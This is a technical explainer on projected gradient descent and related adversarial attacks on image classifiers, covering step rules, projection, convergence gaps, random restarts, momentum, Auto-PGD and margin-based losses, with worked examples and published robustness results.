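# Projected gradient descent attacks on classifiers, and what the size of the input gradient reveals about them

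## What does an attacker with full access to a classifier compute?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers use it mostly to measure a model's robustness, which they report as the share of inputs the model still labels correctly under attack. Each step of the method needs the derivative of a loss with respect to the input. The size of that derivative takes little compute to check and gives a clue about whether an attack failed because the model is robust or only because the derivative was useless, which the test alone can't show.

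Attacks of this general kind are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early instances to 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found ways to construct inputs that fool classifiers by gradient optimisation, and Szegedy's group named them "adversarial examples".

### The classifier and its scores

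A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one of K classes. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels d is 3,072, and the numbers usually lie between 0 and 1. The network first computes K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K, and the class with the largest logit is its answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

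The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives the true class y. The loss is close to zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the input.

Attackers use both cross-entropy and losses built from the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Cross-entropy, however, can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Suppose the true class has probability 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each. The answer is right and the loss is 0.92. If the true class instead has 0.45 and another class has 0.55, the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. Croce and Hein (2020),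 in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that a margin-based loss can be interpreted directly in terms of the classifier's decision, while cross-entropy cannot.

### What counts as a successful attack

An adversarial example is an input x′ that lies within a distance ε of a natural input x and that the classifier gets wrong. For images, x′ must also be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The number ε is the perturbation bound, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Most work on images uses the L-infinity or L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels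 or smaller changes to many.

A common L-infinity bound is 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 0.031 has an L2 length of about 1.7, so L-infinity and L2 bounds can't be compared directly.

The bound is meant to keep the true class fixed, since a change this small should not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. It is a crude model of real attackers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm-bounded threats "highly limited" but defend their use because the definition is exact and a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

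The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the bound. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its derivatives. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data, which PGD does not need. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and typically can only submit inputs and observe outputs, either probabilities or bare labels. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming white-box access by Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the converse does not hold.

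Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A stricter measure would be the share for which no perturbation within the bound causes an error, but nobody can compute that exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Random sampling works for estimating ordinary accuracy, but here it can miss rare failures that an attacker searches for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

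### The input gradient and the first-order estimate

The search relies on the input gradient, the derivative of a loss with respect to the input with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes when that value alone increases slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

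Write g for the input gradient at x and δ for the perturbation. For small δ the loss is approximately linear:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as the bound permits. With an L-infinity bound, each δ_i can take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The best choice is +ε where g_i is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|g_i|, so the total rise is ε times the L1 norm of g. An L2 bound instead limits the sum of the squared δ_i to ε². The best perturbation then points in the same direction as g, and the rise is ε times the L2 norm of g.

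Both results follow from the rule that the estimated rise under any norm is ε times the dual norm of the gradient g. This holds because the dual norm is defined as the largest value the sum can reach when δ has size at most one. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the rule for all Lp norms. If the attack is bounded in Lp, the matching gradient norm is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A report of gradient norms should therefore use L1 for an L-infinity bound and L2 for an L2 bound.

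The estimate also explains why adversarial perturbations do so much more harm than noise of the same size. If the signs of the changes are random, their contributions largely cancel, and the loss typically changes by ε times the L2 norm of the gradient. The attacker chooses the signs so that every contribution increases the loss, which raises it by ε times the L1 norm. When the entries of g are similar in magnitude, the L1 norm is about √d times the L2 norm, or roughly 55 times for the small colour image above.

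More pixels thus give the attacker more terms to add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reasoned that for a linear unit with weights of a given average size, the effect grows in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d, because the usual way of initialising a network makes the typical weight shrink as 1/√d. They proved this growth for many standard architectures at initialisation and still observed it after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

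### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the L-infinity case into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the input gradient once, keeps only the signs, and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

This is the perturbation that attains the first-order estimate. The magnitudes of the nonzero entries of g don't affect the step, but they do affect how much the loss should rise.

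Suppose a classifier has three input values and a logit margin that is linear in them. At some input x, the margin is 0.7 and its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). To lower the margin, the attacker moves each value by ε against the sign of its gradient entry, a change of (−ε, +ε, −ε). The margin falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, where 3.5 is the L1 norm of the gradient. The new margin is 0.7 − 3.5ε, so the decision flips once ε exceeds 0.2. Under an L2 bound, the gradient's L2 norm applies instead. It is √5.25 ≈ 2.29, so the decision flips once ε exceeds 0.7/2.29 ≈ 0.31.

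Even with only three input values, guessing at random usually fails. At an L-infinity bound of 0.25, there are eight ways to move all three values by the full amount, and only the one FGSM selects changes the classifier's answer. The next best lowers the margin by 0.625, which leaves it positive.

If the same model has only two classes, its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is 0.40 at x. The gradient of this loss points opposite to the margin gradient, so the attack takes the same step, but the L1 norm of the loss gradient is 1.16 instead of 3.5. For ε = 0.2, the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.23. The actual rise is 0.29, because the loss curves upwards as the margin shrinks. Since the gradient norm at a given input depends on the loss, it is hard to interpret without knowing which loss was used.

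For logistic regression, the two-class linear model, the FGSM step is exactly the worst perturbation that the L-infinity bound allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, a deep network with maxout units (each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the images altered at the same bound. These results are now historical, since they date from 2014 and used undefended models and a bound far larger than 0.031.

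For a deep network, the first-order estimate is exact only in the limit of tiny perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that curvature could dominate at realistic sizes, but in their experiments the measured damage stayed close to the first-order prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier made the stronger claim that near-linear behaviour is the primary cause of adversarial examples. There is later evidence against a literal reading of that claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the path from an image to its altered version into stretches on which the network is exactly linear, and reports that a path in the FGSM direction tends to cross more of these stretches than a path in a random direction. FGSM still often works, but the gradient at the starting point can become inaccurate well before the end of the step. This is a good reason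 to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each, as PGD does.

### What success and failure prove

A successful attack produces an altered input, and anyone can measure its distance from the original and confirm that the classifier gets it wrong, however crude the attack was. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one loss and one number of steps, found no adversarial example. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write that demonstrating one way around a defence is enough to defeat it, while the defender "must show no attack can succeed".

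The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. If an input counts as lost once any attack succeeds on it, a better attack can lower the measured accuracy, but no attack can raise it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point in terms of loss in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true adversarial risk is the average, over inputs, of the highest loss within the perturbation bound. Any particular attack reaches at most that value, and they call the shortfall the model's "obscurity" to the attack. A low measured risk is equally consistent with a model that has few adversarial examples and one that has many the attack cannot find.

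A weak attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues retested a defence that removes noise from photographs before classification. Its accuracy was 75% in the original type of evaluation, at an L-infinity bound of 2 brightness levels, but fell to zero under their stronger attack. The same effort barely changed the earlier figure of 47% for a model that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. No one could have told from the two original accuracies that the higher one was worthless. Such overestimates were common. Croce and Hein applied the same set of attacks to more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one.

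Proving robustness requires other methods, such as formal verification, which shows mathematically that no perturbation within the bound changes the classifier's answer. NIST describes these methods as promising but limited by the amount of computation they require and the kinds of network they can handle, so attacks remain the main source of evidence for most large models.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. The attack then fails, but Carlini and colleagues stress that the set of adversarial perturbations may be as large as before.

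The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applied it to models without useful gradients and showed that adversarial examples built on a substitute model could often fool them. Researchers still test for masking by comparing a gradient attack with one that uses no derivatives. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's outputs at pairs of nearby points, on a range of kernel-based classifiers and small neural networks. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except one with a Laplace kernel, and the paper concludes that only this model masks its gradients. The evidence that the Laplace model masks its gradients is stronger than the evidence that the others don't, because SPSA can also fail on a model that masks its gradients.

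## How does projected gradient descent run, step by step?

PGD replaces the single large step of FGSM with many short ones and recomputes the input gradient before each. Several short steps can add up to more than the bound, so the method also needs a rule for bringing the altered input back. For one image, an attack with T steps of size α runs as follows:

1. Choose a start point, either the original image or a random point within the bound.
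2. Compute the loss and its input gradient at the current point.
3. Move by α in the direction that raises the loss fastest according to the gradient.
4. If the new point breaks the perturbation bound or has invalid pixel values, replace it with the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are done, keeping the best point found so far.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows, and return the best point from all the runs.

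Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 100 steps from each of 20 starting points take about 2,000 of each per image. The attack usually returns the point with the highest loss, though some software returns the last point instead. An evaluator who only wants robust accuracy should count the image as a failure if the model misclassifies any point in any run, since the point with the highest cross-entropy may be classified correctly even when another is not.

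### The direction and size of a step

Step 3 applies the first-order estimate on a small scale, with the step size α in place of ε. Write v for the step and g for the gradient. For an L-infinity attack, the best v is the sign step, a small version of the FGSM step:

v = α · sign(g)

For an L2 attack, the best v points along g. Dividing g by its own length and multiplying by α gives the normalised step:

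v = α · g / ‖g‖₂

The same argument applies to training, where *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives sign-based updates of a network's weights from it.

As with FGSM, the overall size of the gradient does not affect either step, so dividing g by a billion would change nothing. The normalised step keeps the relative sizes of the entries, but the sign step discards them, so a pixel value with a gradient entry of 0.0001 moves as far as one with an entry of 3.

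A tiny gradient weakens PGD only if rounding errors corrupt its direction or if it is exactly zero. Croce and Hein point out that both can happen when the classifier gives the true class a probability very close to one, because the cross-entropy gradient is then nearly zero and finite-precision arithmetic can round it to exactly zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives a scaling factor for the loss that minimizes the rounding error.

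*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) shows that when a gradient entry is exactly zero, any change to the corresponding pixel within the limit is equally good according to the first-order estimate. Attacks generally follow the convention in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022), which sets sign(0) to 0, so the step leaves that pixel unchanged. If every entry is zero, the sign step is zero, and the normalised step would require a division by zero, which the software has to handle separately.

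An attacker could instead add α times the raw gradient, which keeps the information about its size. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rethinking PGD Attack* on an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity bound ε of 8 of the 256 brightness levels. They searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for sign steps, and from 1 into the tens of thousands for raw steps because the gradients were so small.

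After seven steps, sign-based PGD left 43.19% of the images correctly classified and the raw version left 44.54%, though the raw version had been slightly ahead for the first three steps. By the end, sign steps had pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the bound. Raw steps had pushed only 59.1% there and left many values close to where they started.

The sign isn't essential, though. When Yang and colleagues kept an unclipped running total of the raw steps and clipped only the copy that went into the network, robust accuracy fell to 42.88%. The sign is useful in practice because the attacker knows in advance how far each step will go. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave this as their reason for using it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

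### The projection

For an L-infinity bound, the projection treats each pixel value separately. If the original value is x_i, the altered value must be within ε of x_i and between 0 and 1. The projection moves any value outside this range to the nearer end. With ε = 0.031, a pixel value of 0.98 can fall to 0.949 but rise only to 1.

For an L2 bound, if the perturbation is longer than ε, the projection scales it down to length ε. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards never moves a pixel value further from the original, so the result still satisfies the bound, although it is not always the nearest allowed point.

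The projection can cancel part or all of a step. A pixel value at its limit stays there while the gradient pushes it outwards, and moves again only when its gradient entry changes sign.

### Where the method came from

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the L-infinity version as the "basic iterative method" in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They mainly wanted to know whether altered images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. The method starts at the original image, changes each pixel value by one brightness level per step, and clips the result to both the bound and the valid range. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in brightness levels. For ε = 8 this gives 10 steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the bound. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the iterative method beat FGSM at bounds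 below 48 levels but did not improve at larger ones.

Mądry and colleagues recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative loss. Mądry and colleagues also added the random start and made PGD part of training. At each training step, the attack changes the images to raise the loss, then the training algorithm changes the weights to lower it.

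### An example with two pixel values

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, both 0.5, and let a and b be the offsets the attacker adds to them. The loss is

a + b − 5ab

and the model misclassifies the image when the loss exceeds 0.5. The L-infinity bound is 0.4, so a and b may each lie between −0.4 and 0.4. The gradient is (1 − 5b, 1 − 5a).

At the original image, where a and b are both 0, the gradient is (1, 1). FGSM takes one step of 0.4 in each coordinate, following the gradient's signs, and reaches (0.4, 0.4). The first-order estimate of the loss there is 0.8, but the actual loss is 0.8 − 5 × 0.16 = 0 because the term −5ab cancels the predicted increase.

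PGD with steps of 0.1 does slightly better from the same start. It first moves to (0.1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.15 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). It then moves to (0.2, 0.2), where the loss is 0.2 and the gradient is zero. The sign step is now also zero, so further steps don't move the attack.

The point (0.2, 0.2) is a saddle. Moving a and b together in either direction lowers the loss, but raising a by s and lowering b by the same amount increases it by 5s². An attack that uses only first derivatives can't detect this.

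A start slightly off the diagonal changes the outcome. From (0.05, −0.05), PGD with the same step size takes this path:

| Step | Offsets (a, b) | Loss | Gradient | L1 norm of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.0125 | (1.25, 0.75) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (0.15, 0.05) | 0.1625 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.15) | 0.2125 | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.05) | 0.3125 | (0.75, −0.75) | 1.50 |
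| 4 | (0.40, −0.05) | 0.4500 | (1.25, −1.00) | 2.25 |
| 5 | (0.40, −0.15) | 0.5500 | (1.75, −1.00) | 2.75 |
| 6 | (0.40, −0.25) | 0.6500 | (2.25, −1.00) | 3.25 |
| 7 | (0.40, −0.35) | 0.7500 | (2.75, −1.00) | 3.75 |
| 8 | (0.40, −0.40) | 0.8000 | (3.00, −1.00) | 4.00 |

The second step takes *a* past 0.2 while *b* is still below it. The gradient entry for *b* then turns negative, and the two offsets move apart. The projection cuts *a* from 0.45 to 0.40 at step 4 and brings *b* back to −0.40 at step 8. The model gives a wrong answer from step 5 onwards. The final loss of 0.8 is the highest within the bound.

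The loss rises at every step. The gradient norm first falls to a quarter of its starting value near the saddle, then grows to twice its starting value at the solution.

### How to tell that the attack has converged

Without a constraint, the gradient of a smooth loss is zero at a maximum, and a large gradient means the loss can still be raised. With a constraint, the gradient can be large even at a maximum. At (0.4, −0.4) the gradient is (3, −1), so the attack could raise the loss by increasing a or decreasing b, but both moves would break the bound. The only moves left are decreasing a or increasing b, and both lower the loss.

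Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, therefore measure convergence differently. Their first-order stationary condition is the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient at the current point predicts for any other point within the bound. They adapted it from the Frank-Wolfe gap, an older measure from constrained optimisation. If δ is the current perturbation and g the gradient there, the value for an L-infinity bound is

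c = ε‖g‖₁ − (δ_1g_1 + … + δ_dg_d)

The first term is the most the gradient could contribute within the bound, and the second is the part the current perturbation already uses. Equivalently, c is the sum, over all pixel values, of the size of the gradient entry times the distance the value can still move in the direction of that entry's sign. At the final point of the example, neither value can move any further in that direction, so c is 0. The original formula gives the same result, 0.4 × 4 − (0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.

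Along the successful path, c starts at 0.775, falls to 0.175 after two steps, rises to 0.375 after the third, then declines to 0. Wang and colleagues saw a steadier fall towards zero in 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. They also sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by their value of c, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower values had higher loss and lower model accuracy. They concluded that a value closer to zero means a stronger attack.

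The two-variable example shows why that can't hold in general. At the stalled point (0.2, 0.2) the gradient is zero, so c is also 0, although the loss is only 0.2 and the model still answers correctly. If the loss were concave, meaning that it never curved upwards, c would limit how much moving to any allowed point could raise the loss, but the losses of deep networks are not concave. A value of 0 therefore shows that the attack has converged, but not that it has succeeded or that no adversarial example exists.

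*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes the same ambiguity for a version of PGD with infinitely small steps. This version stops wherever the gradient is zero or points straight out of the allowed set, whether that point is a saddle or a maximum. To address this, the paper adds a small push near saddles in the direction of greatest upward curvature. In the example, that would raise one offset and lower the other.

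Because c is proportional to the gradient, a model with extremely small gradients has a c close to zero even before the attack has moved. The closed formula for c also ignores the pixel range, so c can stay above zero after the attack has converged. For example, with a pixel value of 0.98 and ε = 0.031, the formula allows an increase of 0.031 when only 0.02 is possible. Using the actual remaining distances avoids this second problem.

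A value that stays high has several possible causes, including too few steps. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), which studies a variant of adversarial training, interprets poor convergence as a sign of a rugged loss surface. To support this, it proves that for a one-dimensional input, if the attack has enough steps to travel further than ε, a value above zero means that the steps did not all point the same way.

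### Step size and number of steps

The step size times the number of steps limits how far any pixel value can move. An attack that starts from the original image needs this product to be at least ε to reach the edge of the bound. One that starts from a random point may need as much as 2ε, because a value may have to cross from one edge to the other. In the example, ten steps of 0.01 from (0.05, −0.05) would end at (0.15, 0.05), where the loss is 0.16 and the attack is still well short of success.

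This mistake can make PGD weaker than FGSM, which always takes a step of the full size ε. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD with ten steps of 0.01 did less damage than FGSM to classifiers on two cybersecurity datasets. PGD grew steadily stronger with larger steps and overtook FGSM at a step size of about 0.05. The paper attributes the effect to tabular data with standardised features, but ten steps of 0.01 can't move a pixel value by more than 0.1 either, even if the bound is larger. The paper proposes a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, but a pixel value then reaches the edge of its allowed range only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

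Steps that are too large can instead make the attack jump back and forth across the region it needs to reach. In the two-variable example, suppose the attack starts at a random point in the allowed square. The loss exceeds 0.2 only when one offset is above 0.2 and the other is below. If both offsets start below 0.2, they rise together, and the attack succeeds if one crosses 0.2 before the other. If both cross in the same step, both gradient entries turn negative, the next step takes the offsets back, and the attack alternates between two points indefinitely. This happens for three in eight starts with steps of 0.4, one in eight with steps of 0.1, and one in sixteen with steps of 0.05. Smaller steps require a correspondingly longer run.

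Most evaluators choose a middle step size. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4 on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, and reports that the loss levelled off before the last step. Wang and colleagues compared step sizes for 20-step PGD during training, and got the most robust networks with ε/2 and ε/4. No fixed value is best for every model, so later variants set the step size automatically.

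Additional steps help less and less, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. In the seven-step test by Yang and colleagues, sign-based PGD lowered robust accuracy from 65.5% after one step to 46.7% after three, but the seventh step lowered it by only 0.24 percentage points. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes and found that the loss usually levelled off early, at a lower value than their own variant reached. Very small steps delayed the plateau but did not improve the result.

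### Random starts and restarts

A random start makes an attack unlikely to begin at a point where it can't progress, and restarts reduce the risk further. In the example, one random start with steps of 0.1 fails with probability 1/8, and three independent starts all fail with probability 1/512. Repeating the run from the original image wouldn't help, because it would follow the same path to the saddle each time.

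Restarts matter more when results vary more between runs. Mądry and colleagues measured this variation for five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, using both normally trained and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points within the bound until the loss levelled off. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

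The end points were far apart, about as far as random points within the bound, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The two-variable loss shows a simple version of this pattern because it reaches the same maximum of 0.8 at the opposite corners (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4).

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only first derivatives would find much better maxima than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. The 100,000 starts per image make the result reliable for each image tested, but five images are weak evidence about a whole test set, and even weaker evidence about defences with differently shaped loss surfaces.

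Their own results show that restarts can matter even so. For the adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, with steps of 0.01, robust accuracy was:

| Steps | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty starts lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. This is compatible with the runs ending at similar losses, because an image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds, and near the decision boundary a small difference in loss can decide whether a run succeeds. The longer runs may have helped partly because 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4, less than the 0.6 between opposite edges of the bound.

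More recent work suggests that restarts affect the measured accuracy more than the ranking of models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its attacks with three random starts per image, and they succeeded more often, but the comparison between the two kinds of network stayed the same. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses five random starts for each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, and keeps the perturbation that lowers the logit margin most. Across 20 image encoders, the rankings from one start and from five had a rank correlation above 0.97.

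Some authors also use extra steps and restarts to look for gradient masking. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, found that adding either lowered its model's robust accuracy only slightly, and concluded that the model does not mask its gradients. The result shows that the attack had little to gain from more steps or restarts, but it is weak evidence against masking. If the gradient is zero over most of the allowed region, more steps don't help the attack either, and more restarts help very little.

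## What do the later variants of the attack change?

Researchers have tried replacing every part of plain PGD: the update rule, the step size, the loss, the start point and the fixed perturbation bound. On most adversarially trained models, these changes lower the measured robust accuracy by a few percentage points at most, but on one model, changing only the loss lowers it from more than 80% to almost zero.

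### Momentum

A PGD step depends only on the gradient at the current point, so the attack can zigzag when the gradient keeps changing direction. Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the gradient g with a running total m:

m ← μm + g / ‖g‖₁

x′ ← x′ + α · sign(m)

The number μ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next step. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives every step the same weight, so the size of the gradient has no effect here either. Without the division, a single point with a very large gradient could determine the direction of many later steps.

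Momentum can carry an attack across a flat spot. In the earlier example with two pixel values, PGD started from the original image and stopped at (0.2, 0.2), where the gradient is zero. With momentum it would keep moving, but the two offsets would stay equal, so the loss would never exceed 0.2.

The measured gains from momentum are small. Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy loss and steps of ε/4, with and without momentum. Momentum lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues from 44.83% to 44.81%, and of their MNIST model from 90.88% to 90.29%.

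### Auto-PGD and its step size

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced, adjusts its own step size, so the user only chooses the number of steps. Let x_k be the altered input after k steps, η the current step size and P the projection. For an L-infinity bound, each step is

z = P(x_k + η · sign(g))

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that move and adds a quarter of the previous one. The first iteration has no previous move to add, so it is an ordinary PGD step.

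The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the perturbation bound, so the first step sends every pixel value with a nonzero gradient entry to the edge of its allowed range. APGD then reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

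- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not increased since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first would miss, such as a loss that rises for several steps and then drops back in one. After each halving, APGD continues from the best point it has found. Halving the step size at every checkpoint up to step 93 would reduce it from 2ε to ε/64.

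The attack uses large steps to explore the allowed region and small ones to climb towards a nearby maximum. Because the checkpoints scale with the length of the run, a longer run spends more steps exploring. Croce and Hein tried budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained models. With a larger budget, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

APGD still uses only first derivatives. If it starts from the original image in the example with two pixel values, both offsets get the same update at every step, so it stays on the diagonal, as plain PGD does.

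### Losses based on the logit margin

An attack can raise its loss and still fail if the loss is a poor guide to misclassification. Cross-entropy can be higher for an input the model classifies correctly than for one it gets wrong. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. For a ResNet-18, they found 190 images on which PGD failed but a margin-based attack succeeded. On these images, PGD's failed attempts had an average cross-entropy 0.105 higher than the margin-based attack's successful ones. More steps or a better step size would have pushed PGD further towards high cross-entropy rather than misclassification. Across their tests, this problem affected between 1.5% and 3% of images.

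The margin-based attack comes from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its loss is the logit margin with the sign reversed:

margin loss = (largest other logit) − z_y

The gradient of the margin loss is the difference between the gradients of two logits, without the softmax weights that make the cross-entropy gradient shrink as the classifier becomes confident. However, multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin loss and its gradient ten times larger without changing any decision, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient.

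Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence. Write z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on for the logits sorted from largest to smallest. Then

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant doesn't change their ratio. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and becomes positive once the classifier is wrong.

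Suppose the logits are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The margin loss is −1, DLR is −1/3 and cross-entropy is 0.36. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the margin loss to −10 and cross-entropy to about 0.00005, but DLR is still −1/3.

The denominator uses the third-largest logit because the second-largest would make the gradient zero on correctly classified inputs. For those inputs, z_y is the largest logit, so dividing by z_(1) − z_(2) would always give −1. DLR therefore needs at least three classes.

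The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. A positive constant in the denominator would make no difference to a sign step, and DLR would then produce exactly the same steps as the margin loss. But the third logit depends on the input as well. Let r be the ratio (z_y − z_(2)) / (z_y − z_(3)), and let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to the input. While the classifier is still right, the DLR gradient points in the direction

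∇z_(2) − (1 − r)∇z_y − r∇z_(3)

The attack thus raises the second logit and lowers a mixture of the true class's logit and the third. When the second logit is far below the true class's and barely above the third, r is close to 1 and most of the downward push goes to the third logit. As the second logit approaches the true class's, r approaches 0 and the direction approaches that of the margin loss.

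For an attack that aims at one particular wrong class t, Croce and Hein use

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

With the original denominator, the loss would again be stuck at −1 whenever t had the third-largest logit. The targeted version avoids this by averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits, so it needs at least four classes.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use the margin between probabilities instead of logits as their loss. This loss is p_max − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_max is the largest probability of any wrong class. Its gradient is p_y times the gradient of −log p_y plus p_max times the gradient of log p_max. It therefore combines an untargeted attack with one targeted at the most likely wrong class, and the targeted part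 gains weight as that class becomes more likely.

When p_y is very close to 1, all the softmax probabilities are nearly constant, so the gradient of the probability margin is close to zero, as it is for cross-entropy. Logit margins have the advantage of avoiding this problem. Xie and colleagues tested the probability margin loss on leading adversarially trained models, so their results provide little evidence about overconfident ones.

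### Does the loss or the step size matter more?

Croce and Hein compared the three main losses on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. They ran PGD with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, which gives six fixed settings. Each setting had the same budget as APGD, 100 steps from each of five starts. Momentum with steps of ε/4 was most often the best fixed setting for all three losses. The table compares that setting's average robust accuracy with APGD's, and the last column counts the models on which APGD beat all six settings.

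| Loss | Momentum, steps of ε/4 | APGD | Models on which APGD won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Switching from the fixed setting to APGD lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, while switching from cross-entropy to one of the other losses lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Changing the loss had a larger effect on average, even though APGD both adjusts the step size and returns to its best point after each halving.

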